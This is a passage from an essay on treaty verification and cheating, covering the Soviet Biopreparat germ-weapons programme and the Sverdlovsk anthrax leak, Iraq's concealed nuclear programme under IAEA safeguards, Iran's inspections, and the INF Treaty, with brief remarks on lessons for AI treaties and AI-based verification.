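Estimates of the staff are rougher. The Federation of American Scientists gives two sets of figures. The first is 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry weapons laboratories. The second is more than 40,000 people, including 9,000 scientists, in at least 47 laboratories and test sites. Some of the uncertainty is about whom to count, because about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, which are legitimate products but also useful to anyone planning to use the weapons.

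At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war with the United States seemed near. The programme's delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas spent about ten years interviewing former Soviet scientists and others for a history of the programme, but could not establish whom the weapons were meant to be used against. The American officials who doubted the military value of germ weapons may have been partly right, but they were wrong to assume that Moscow would therefore not build them.

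Fluegel (2025) points out in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the same equipment can produce a medicine or a weapon. A satellite photograph of an institute therefore gave little idea of what was growing inside.

The institutes also had layers of cover stories. They told outsiders that they did ordinary civilian research, and told much of their staff that they worked on defence against foreign germ weapons, which the treaty allows. Very few people had clearance to know that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the main virus institute, in Siberia, only 30 out of 4,200 people did. If the same proportion held for all 40,000 people in the programme, fewer than 300 would have known officially. Many more must have guessed. Igor Domaradsky, one of the programme's senior scientists, thought that only someone naive could fail to understand what the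 work was for.

Those who guessed had nobody safe to tell. The KGB kept two departments inside each institute, no newspaper would have printed the story, and there was no independent scientific body or opposition party to take it to. *Pravda* reported that the Convention had taken effect but left out the articles stating what it banned. Some Biopreparat scientists later claimed they had never heard of the treaty. Colleagues in the military institutes knew about it, and their superiors told them the Americans were cheating too.

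Foreigners had little chance of meeting any of these people, and even an epidemic could go unnoticed abroad. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a city on the same sea as the weapons test site. People abroad first heard of it 31 years later, when *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) published a translation of the official Soviet report.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

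A second accident was harder to hide. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. Maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, had failed to replace a filter in a vent of the anthrax plant, but Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on tainted meat.

The first reports abroad came through émigrés. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt mentioned a germ accident with thousands of deaths, without giving details. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American response through declassified files. A CIA report from October treated a weapons accident as one possible explanation but found the evidence insufficient. After fuller stories appeared early in 1980, American analysts re-examined satellite pictures and intercepts from the previous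 spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city. The government had held this evidence for most of a year, but analysts did not know where to look until they heard the rumours.

By March 1980 an interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the Sverdlovsk site still had an active weapons programme. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* includes the department's own dissent. The department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but found too little evidence of current production.

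Washington asked Moscow for an explanation on 17 March, during the Convention's first review conference in Geneva. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied three days later. Its reply, translated in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), said that cattle had caught anthrax naturally, that people had eaten the meat, and that there had been no quarantine. It also accused the Americans of trying to cast a shadow on the treaty. A Soviet official complained that everything said at an earlier meeting had been in the press within 24 hours.

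The meat story was plausible because anthrax was endemic in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. Meselson doubted the agency's sources, most of whom were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April said he had noticed nothing extraordinary. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings in three American cities, and the following year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

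The American account also had errors. Early versions described an explosion, and some estimates of the death toll reached 2,000. The Reagan administration also linked its accusations about Sverdlovsk to a charge that Soviet allies had used a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, later found the yellow rain charge unsubstantiated. The same agencies were right about anthrax, but after that it was reasonable to distrust them.

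Meselson could not visit Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and he returned in August 1993. His team collected interviews, victim lists, autopsy slides and weather records, and published the results in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern, and the slides showed that people had inhaled the spores.

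The study did not settle how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson calculated between a few milligrams and a gram of spores, an amount that could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. A former deputy director of Biopreparat later supported them, saying that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Investigators with access to the city, the slides and the victims' families could prove a leak, but they still needed an insider to establish a violation.

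### Why suspicion did not lead to more

The United States protested several times under Carter and Reagan, and in 1986 its Defense Intelligence Agency publicly accused the Soviet Union of going far beyond what the treaty allowed. But nobody had a right to visit Compound 19, and a complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto.

The Americans also had trouble convincing others. In April 1980 a British minister, Douglas Hurd, said only that some features of the reports "remain puzzling" and that Britain supported the American request for clarification (Hansard 1980). Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* presented the affair as another overreaction by the Carter administration.

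The Americans badly underestimated the programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, reports that they judged US intelligence on it in the 1970s to be "meager and often of dubious value", and only a little better in the 1980s. A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Why the United States underestimated the Soviet BW threat*, argues more harshly that the clues were available, in implausible explanations for outbreaks, credible informants and strange activity in reconnaissance pictures. Those clues are easier to recognise in hindsight, and at the time the same agencies also believed their informants about yellow rain.

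Exposure may even have made the programme harder to find. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, later said that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had ordered the defence minister to scrap the anthrax plant. But the laboratories, Yeltsin said, had moved to another region. The Soviet Union built a replacement at Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan. The Americans did not learn its full extent until a team visited in 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent.

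### Pasechnik and the Kremlin

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His information indicated that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated after a decade of satellite pictures and intercepts.

The journalist David Hoffman later obtained Soviet papers that show how the Kremlin reacted, and published translations of some of them. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a Foreign Ministry proposal from January 1990 to tell the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and to exchange some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. A day later the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the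 proposal as badly worded. Two Central Committee staff members complained that Karpov had no right to disclose the subject at all.

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. (Leitenberg dates it to March, but Hoffman's date of 14 May fits the Soviet papers, which include a letter about it sent to Gorbachev the next day.) The two governments kept the protest quiet, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. Between then and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Gorbachev and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, up to fifteen times. The Soviet leaders kept denying it. Shevardnadze's notes for an August 1990 meeting with the US Secretary of State, James Baker, include the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

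Leitenberg says the Politburo's papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme. They also show that the military habitually lied to him, and the letter of 15 May gave him a very selective account. When Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, brought Karpov the official reply to the protest, Karpov told him that none of it was true. A foreign government that relies on assurances from the leader of such a state has to worry both that the leader is lying and that someone has lied to the leader.

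British and American experts finally visited some of the sites in January 1991. Their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing and did not admit to a weapons programme, but the experts left more suspicious than when they arrived.

The prospect of inspections under a different treaty had affected Soviet policy earlier. In talks on chemical weapons under President Carter, the United States insisted that only on-site inspections could verify a ban, and the Soviets balked, according to the U.S. State Department. By November 1986 the Politburo expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors to Soviet sites, and it began to discuss destroying the stocks of biological weapons while keeping the rest of the programme. Inspectors could have recognised the stocks more easily than the research. The expectation of inspections thus led the Politburo to plan a step that years of accusations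 had not brought about. The military and Biopreparat repeatedly won postponements, and destruction apparently did not start until late 1989.

Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, and said so publicly that spring. Leitenberg thinks American pressure forced the admission, and notes that Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials responsible but never did. That autumn Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States and supplied much more detail.

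In September 1992 Russia signed a statement with Britain and the United States promising access to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then insisted on first settling definitions and rules for the visits, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996 without opening the three main Defence Ministry laboratories, which were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Biopreparat's former institutes were easier to enter, because American and European programmes were paying to convert them to civilian work. Russia has since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, and has made it a crime to reveal information about it.

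### The smallpox campaign

While building up Biopreparat, the Soviet Union was also a leading partner in the World Health Organization's successful campaign to eradicate smallpox. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet virologist, instigated the campaign, according to the EA Forum's *Smallpox Eradication Programme*. The United States contributed money and the Soviet Union contributed vaccine. D. A. Henderson, who led the work from 1967, recalls in *From Russia without love* that the goal was to finish in ten years. The last natural infection came in October 1977, less than ten months after that deadline.

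There is little evidence that the Soviet Union used the campaign to recruit staff or collect virus strains for its weapons, which would have been a clear case of a member cheating from inside a joint project. The one striking link is Zhdanov himself, who was among the scientists who lobbied the Central Committee in 1971 to expand the weapons programme. But there is no good evidence that the campaign supplied strains. The Soviet Union had started turning smallpox into a weapon before 1971 (Chas Bartolome, *Biopreparat*, 2022), and its scientists had their own collection of the virus in Moscow. The secret programme therefore ran alongside the campaign, with some overlap at the top.

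The Soviet Union still gained from the success of the smallpox eradication campaign, without having to steal anything. As the disease disappeared, governments stopped vaccinating, so each year more of the world's population had no immunity. The Soviet Union was left as the only country with stocks of the virus as a weapon. Its honest help with eradication had made cheating on a separate treaty more valuable.

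The World Health Organization continued to trust its Russian partners. It asked all laboratories except two, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to destroy their smallpox virus. The Russian stocks later moved from Moscow to Vector, the former weapons institute. The encyclopedia article *Smallpox* records that the organisation inspected Vector in June 1995 and found it acceptable.

### Closed society or missing inspectors?

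The Convention gave its members no right to inspect one another, so Biopreparat's concealment cannot be attributed to the Soviet Union's closed society alone. The case therefore does not show that a closed state can hide almost anything from its treaty partners. A democracy could also have exploited such a treaty, though it would have had trouble keeping a programme of 40,000 employees secret for fifteen years.

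Sverdlovsk offers some evidence of what openness can reveal without inspections. Soviet journalists began to challenge the meat story in print only when Gorbachev relaxed the controls on them. In August 1990 Natalya Zenova wrote in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a national weekly, that an accident at the military laboratory had caused the epidemic, and the paper called for a legislative inquiry. The secret programme was still running, and no foreign inspector had yet visited it. The main change was in what a newspaper could publish. The evidence is limited because the Western press had been making the same accusation for ten years and Zenova knew where to look, but it suggests that a free press would have uncovered much of the story in 1979.

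Inspectors would probably have made it difficult to keep large stocks of weapons, as the Politburo's worries in 1986 imply. They might also have raised suspicions sooner, though inspectors in 1975, unlike the visitors of 1991, would have had no information from a defector like Pasechnik to guide them. I doubt they would have found the research, which was scattered through institutes that also did genuine civilian work.

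The United States also gave Moscow a reason to doubt American compliance. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the American programme was secretly continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about the operation only in early 1971. It had stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee's decision.

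Leitenberg seems to have changed his view of the damage. In their 2012 history, he and Zilinskas wrote that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later he told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He pointed out that the Central Committee papers never mention it, and he had also interviewed Soviet officials and scientists. The omission proves little, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992 and the decision was made in 1971. The interviews are better evidence. The two statements are compatible if the deception encouraged the Soviets to expand their anthrax work but did not cause their decision to violate the treaty.

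American openness did not convince Soviet officials that the United States was complying. The United States had closed its programme and invited Soviet officials to see the former weapons sites. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme, but Soviet officials kept telling their scientists and one another that one existed.

### The Convention in 2026

The Convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States refused to support it. Members are supposed to exchange annual declarations about their biological activities, but these are voluntary and nobody checks them. In its declarations under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union admitted only to defensive work. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites a 2025 count in which 113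 members submitted declarations and 74 of them restricted access to theirs, leaving 39 that the public could read.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and put verification back on the agenda. The group decides by consensus. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of its draft report, and in August 2026 the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of that month delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, at least provisionally, including nearly all of a passage on what future talks on verification might cover. Adopting it would commit the members only to more talks, not to inspections. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian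 ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding", as reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

In a speech to the United Nations in September 2025, President Trump promised that the United States would take the lead in getting the Convention enforced, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". According to Fluegel, the administration had taken no further action by December 2025. Fluegel thought the speech was more valuable as a sign of American interest than as a technical plan.

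An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review describes how such a system could, without site visits, compare the declarations with public information such as budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. It could then flag odd changes for a human analyst, like a sudden drop in publications from a busy laboratory. That might have given a clue to Biopreparat, if the scientists who moved into secret work stopped publishing, but most of the other records would have been secret or false. The article warns that the system might flag open countries too often while missing problems in countries that publish little. It would have almost no data on the Russian Defence Ministry's three closed laboratories, which may be one reason Moscow praised the idea.

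## Iraq: a hidden nuclear programme beside inspected sites

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for inspections. Iraq promised under the treaty never to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main research centre. During the 1980s Iraq nevertheless built up a large secret weapons programme, which had begun in other buildings at that centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much stronger powers uncovered most of it in little more than a year. Inspection then failed in the opposite way, when Iraq gave up its forbidden weapons but never convinced the United States that it had done so. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed.

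### What the inspectors were there to check

A state that joins the treaty without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check these accounts by measuring the material and monitoring the places that hold it. They are looking for signs that the state has diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the designers of this system concentrated on declared facilities, and that before 1991 national intelligence services gave the IAEA few tips about any others.

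Iraq's declared facilities were at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad with hundreds of buildings. Inspectors could enter only four places there: two research reactors, a store of fresh fuel and a small fuel workshop. Rich Hooper, who later took part in 15 inspections in Iraq, describes the site in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Israeli aircraft had destroyed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, and Iraq responded by surrounding the complex with an earth bank more than 30 metres high. The bank defended against low-flying aircraft, but it also kept visitors from seeing how much Iraq was building.

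Inspectors came twice a year, in April and November, and Iraq could use the inspected buildings for other work between visits. According to the IAEA's record of a 1991 Board meeting, Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium inside safeguarded facilities.

These weaknesses were public knowledge by the early 1980s. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* criticises advance notice, limited authority and other loopholes. It also reports that Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976. This looks suspicious because the Soviet Union had a treaty of friendship with Iraq, but a more hostile inspector would have had no right to inspect anything more.

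Governments share some of the blame. A weapons expert who joined the Agency's Iraq team full-time in 1994 says in the PNNL interviews that governments had designed safeguards on the assumption that a state which signed the treaty would keep it. He adds that by the late 1980s open sources clearly showed Iraqi interest in centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and that some intelligence services also knew of it. Nobody pressed the Agency to ask questions. According to an IAEA paper, questions would probably not have led far. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and several major powers openly preferred Iraq. The Agency could have requested a special inspection, a visit outside the usual routine, but its Board would probably not have backed one.

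### The programme the inspectors missed

The secret programme was large. Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) judges that the programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. Another Washington Institute analysis puts its cost at $10–15 billion and its staff at about 20,000, roughly half that of the Soviet germ weapons programme, though Iraq had only a small fraction of the Soviet population.

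Iraq enriched uranium in two main ways, one much harder for outsiders to detect than the other. The first was a method from the wartime American bomb project, which the Americans had dropped as inefficient. Jafar Jafar, the physicist who led the Iraqi programme, later told inspectors that he chose it partly because nobody would be looking for it. Iraq made almost all of the equipment itself, and apparently no one outside a core group knew about the work. The second method used centrifuges, which Iraqi industry could not make on its own. Iraqi buyers therefore turned to foreign suppliers, whom a closed society could not silence as it could its own engineers, and the purchases left a trail.

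After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned a crash programme to make one or two bombs from the highly enriched uranium in its reactor fuel. Iraq had declared this fuel, and inspectors had counted it correctly for years. Because inspections were months apart, even correct accounting might have revealed the diversion only after the bombs were finished. War prevented Iraq from carrying out the plan.

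### What Iraq gained from belonging

Iraq was both an active member of the IAEA and a country it inspected. IAEA's *Statement Made By the Governor from Iraq in the Board of Governors* (1987) shows that Iraq had a seat on the Agency's Board of Governors in February of that year. In Kay and Sutterlin (2000), *Interview with David Kay*, an oral history recorded for the United Nations, the American inspector says Iraq was "almost always" on the Board. That was one reason the Security Council in 1991 gave responsibility for the new nuclear inspections to the Agency's Director General, Hans Blix, rather than the Board. Kay's secretary tracked which countries requested copies of his inspection reports, and the first two were always Iraq and Iran.

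There is good evidence for a modest version of the common claim that Iraqi officials used this position to learn how inspection worked. Iraq knew which buildings the inspectors would visit, roughly when, and what they would measure. It also seems to have fitted its statements to what the Agency already knew. In April 1991, when the Security Council required a full account of its nuclear material, Iraq listed only what it had previously declared under safeguards, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kay later noticed the same habit. The Iraqis denied any purchase they thought inspectors knew nothing about, and otherwise admitted to the amount they thought inspectors knew of. Reading the Agency's reports would have helped with this, though nobody has shown how much.

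Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, gave the Institute for Science and International Security a more specific account. He said the programme drew up reading lists from the Agency's index of nuclear literature but obtained many of the documents elsewhere, because anyone ordering through the Agency "might get asked questions". Hamza is a doubtful witness. Times Higher Education reported that David Albright, the institute's head and once Hamza's ally, later said Hamza had exaggerated his own importance and that his memoir was full of technical errors. But this story is modest enough to be believable, and it implies that Iraq saw contact with the Agency as a danger as well as a help. The bolder claim that Iraqis served as inspectors and reported back to Baghdad remains unproven, and Iraq had little need for such spies because the Agency announced its visits in advance.

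Iraq's membership of the Agency was probably more useful as cover than as a source of knowledge about weapons. Every part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, where Iraq had an accepted reason to employ nuclear physicists and buy specialised equipment. The Agency could teach Iraq little about bombs, because it had no mandate to work on weapons and very few of its staff had ever done so. The most valuable secret Iraq obtained, its centrifuge design, came from Urenco, an enrichment company set up jointly by three democracies (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands). Iraq did not belong to Urenco and got the design through a German who was working with the Iraqis.

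A member of a joint AGI project could have the same kind of cover, since its official role would explain why it was training specialists and buying chips. Unlike Iraq in its dealings with the IAEA, it would also have regular contact with people who know how to build the system it has promised not to build alone.

### How the programme came to light

In April 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It allowed inspectors to go anywhere in Iraq at any time, question anyone, demand any document and use any technology. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles.

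The first team arrived in May under Demetrius Perricos, a Greek inspector with long experience of ordinary safeguards. Kay says it made a normal IAEA inspection and found nothing, but Perricos remembers it differently in the PNNL interviews. He says his team photographed a plant at Tarmiya that had an unusually large electricity supply and that the Iraqis described as a chemical works. Back in Vienna, an American veteran of the wartime bomb project sorted the pictures into two piles and explained that uranium would have gone through one building and then the other, so the team may have found evidence without recognising it.

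The next discovery depended on luck. American analysts saw in satellite photographs that the Iraqis had buried large objects beside Tuwaitha before the inspectors came and were digging them up as the inspectors left. One analyst remembered seeing the same odd shapes at another site, which nobody had thought was nuclear.

Kay went to Baghdad in June to find these objects, but Washington would not let him show the photographs to the Iraqis. For days the Iraqis said they had no idea what he meant, took him to the wrong places, and moved the equipment from one military camp to another. The Agency's rules at the time made this easy, because Blix had told his inspectors to give at least a day's notice of where they were going. Kay eventually told his escorts that the team would drive "toward" a base it had already visited, then turned off at a different one. The commander refused to let the inspectors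 in but allowed them to climb a water tower just inside the fence. From there they saw a convoy of more than 85 vehicles fleeing through a back exit. Some of the team drove round and photographed the enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

On 7 July Iraq wrote to the UN Secretary-General offering an account of its "peaceful nuclear programme", according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry. Eleven days later the IAEA's Board declared that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, the first such finding under the treaty. Iraq still denied that it had wanted a bomb. That September a source inside the country revealed where officials were temporarily keeping the programme's papers. Inspectors arrived in time, found proof of weapons work, and spent days in a car park because they refused to hand the documents back.

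This success required both foreign intelligence and the right to enter. Without the satellite photographs, Kay would not have known which camps to visit, but intelligence had also missed a great deal. American planners mistakenly thought Al-Atheer, the site where Iraq planned to design its weapon, was still under construction, and during the war they left its main building alone and bombed the cafeteria. Kay thought intelligence improved only when inspectors reported back what they had seen. He also worried about how this exchange would look, and Iraq later had good reason to complain about it.

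Even with these powers, inspectors did not have free access to people. Early on, many Iraqi scientists talked readily in English. Jafar once kept Kay's team until about midnight, explaining in detail how Iraq would have built a bomb if it had wanted one, which revealed that it had tried. Officials then insisted that scientists speak Arabic through government interpreters, and often sent spokesmen who knew little about the work. Hooper recalls a drawing of a centrifuge that some of the world's best experts could not understand. The Iraqis took two years to produce the man who understood it, and he explained it in five minutes. Hooper thinks that open access to such people would have cut four years of work on the centrifuges to about four months.

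### Disarmed but not believed

Kay believed that inspectors had almost all the important nuclear information by the middle of 1992. Iraq had by then destroyed many of its other forbidden weapons, but it was still lying, and it had destroyed so much in secret that it could not easily prove what was gone. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected after a family quarrel. Coe and Vaynman credit his defection with exposing most of Iraq's biological weapons programme and more of its nuclear one. Like the Soviet defector from Biopreparat six years earlier, Kamel revealed what years of other work had missed, but this time inspectors had been in the country with the right to go anywhere.

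Kamel's defection improved the inspections. Iraq admitted what al-Atheer had been for, three years after inspectors had it blown up, and gave them access to the people who had done the work. The defection also did lasting damage to Iraq's credibility, because anyone could discount a later clean inspection report by pointing out that the reports had looked fairly clean in July 1995, the month before Kamel defected.

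By 1996 Iraq had no forbidden weapons and had suspended its programmes, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was mainly protecting himself, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown, rather than trying to make Iran think he might be armed, which is a common explanation. The inspectors wanted to visit his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also where he slept. In recorded meetings, his officials discuss whether agreeing to a particular inspection would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked involved the palaces or the security service that guarded him.

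Saddam's fear was reasonable, because the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with Iraqis who were plotting a coup. Like the Soviet Union when it refused Open Skies, Iraq would have had a reason to keep foreigners out whether or not it was hiding weapons. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, though some intelligence analysts pointed to the other motive.

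Iraq's behaviour had other causes. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq associated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes a dilemma for the leadership, since confessing to more would make it harder to get sanctions lifted, but continued denial would keep them in place. The leadership also had trouble controlling its own officials, so Iraq's behaviour towards inspectors did not always reflect a decision by Saddam.

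In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was good at hiding things, the analysts expected to find little direct evidence, so finding little did not trouble them.

That reasoning can be reasonable in itself. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a programme exists, and believes that inspectors would find a real one only one time in ten. If they find nothing, the analyst should still be about 78 per cent sure. If the inspectors would find it seven times in ten, the same empty search should lower the figure to about 55 per cent, and a second independent search to about 26. The conclusion therefore depends on how good the analyst thinks the inspectors are. The Americans seem to have based their estimate on the failures of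 the 1980s and early 1990s, and given too little credit to what inspectors had learned since. As time passed without evidence, Iraq appeared to them increasingly skilled at concealment.

Inspectors could make a similar mistake. The weapons expert in the PNNL interviews spent a long time trying to find out why two Iraqi teams that should have worked together had no record of doing so. The gap looked like concealment until he put both teams at one table and saw that they hated each other.

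Inspectors returned in November 2002 and worked until shortly before the invasion in March 2003. Kay, a leading critic of UN inspections before the war, later ran the Iraq Survey Group. In January 2004 he told the US Senate, "We were almost all wrong" (quoted in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq*). He told the Arms Control Association that the inspectors and sanctions had been more effective than any of the critics had thought.

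Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that Saddam would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered him, and that this would have prevented the war. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which satisfied Washington and cost little compared with the war, to answer the objection that nobody can prove a negative. But the group worked under military occupation, after the government it was investigating had fallen. Saddam might also have doubted that proof of disarmament would end American efforts to remove him, in which case he had little to gain by providing it.

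### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA began to reform its safeguards system while its inspectors were still finding equipment in Iraq. In the autumn of 1991, Blix enlarged his safeguards advisory group and asked it for proposals. Hooper managed the reform programme that followed, which was supposed to take two years but took longer. It led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, an agreement that states can sign in addition to their ordinary safeguards agreement.

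A state with an Additional Protocol has to tell the Agency about more of its nuclear activities, and about certain places that hold no nuclear material, such as buildings next to a declared facility. Inspectors can visit these places, and can follow up suspicions about other sites with much less political difficulty. With a protocol in force in the 1980s, they could have asked to see inside the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Tarmiya would have been harder to discover, because someone would first have had to suspect it.

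The weapons expert in the PNNL interviews calls it misleading to describe the Protocol as access "anytime, anywhere", as newspapers sometimes do. The expert thinks no state would freely agree to the powers that inspectors had in Iraq after 1991, which Iraq accepted because it had lost a war.

Baker finds that safeguards with an Additional Protocol have had no known major failure, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. That is encouraging, but only a few attempts to cheat under the stronger rules are known, and a successful attempt would remain unknown. States that intend to cheat can also decline to sign the protocol. When inspectors do discover something, governments still have to agree on how to respond. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt, the Agency's former head of safeguards, complained that "non-compliance" still had no settled meaning after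 more than 35 years. He asked why the Board had not referred South Korea or Egypt to the Security Council over problems that came up in 2004 and 2005. South Korea was a democracy by then, so democracies can also have undeclared nuclear work to explain.

### Iran

Iran shows how much the Protocol depends on consent. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. At the time the IAEA had only its old, limited rights in Iran. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol for about two years, then again from 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped in 2021. Even while the Protocol was in force, important evidence came from spies. In 2018 Israeli agents removed part of an archive on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and FDD (2019), a Washington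 think tank hostile to the nuclear deal, urged the IAEA to demand the rest.

Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The Agency has also been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, which it should normally verify every month. Its latest reported inspection was at the Bushehr power station on 12–15 September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).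 The bombed sites remain closed to inspectors. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities, and it worries that someone will misuse what inspectors learn. Iran may well be hiding something, but after two rounds of air strikes, in June 2025 and again from February 2026, it would have reason to keep the plant's location secret even if the plant were empty.

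## The INF Treaty: a closed state accepts inspectors

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to let Americans live beside one of its missile factories and check what came out of the gate. Unlike Iraq, which let inspectors go anywhere because it had lost a war, the Soviet Union agreed to this without having been defeated. The treaty is the best evidence that closed states can open up, but the opening was narrow. The Soviet government was still hiding Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program, while American inspectors were counting its missiles.

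### What the treaty banned and how each side checked

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The most important were the Soviet SS-20, which could reach targets throughout Europe, and the American Pershing II, which could hit the Soviet Union from West Germany with very little warning. By the end of May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

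Verification started with each side giving the other a list of its missiles, launchers and related sites. Each side updated its list every six months and reported whenever it moved missiles between sites. In baseline inspections in July and August 1988, the two sides checked these lists at 133 Soviet facilities and 31 American ones. Inspectors then watched crews destroy the missiles by crushing, burning, blowing up or launching them, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed.

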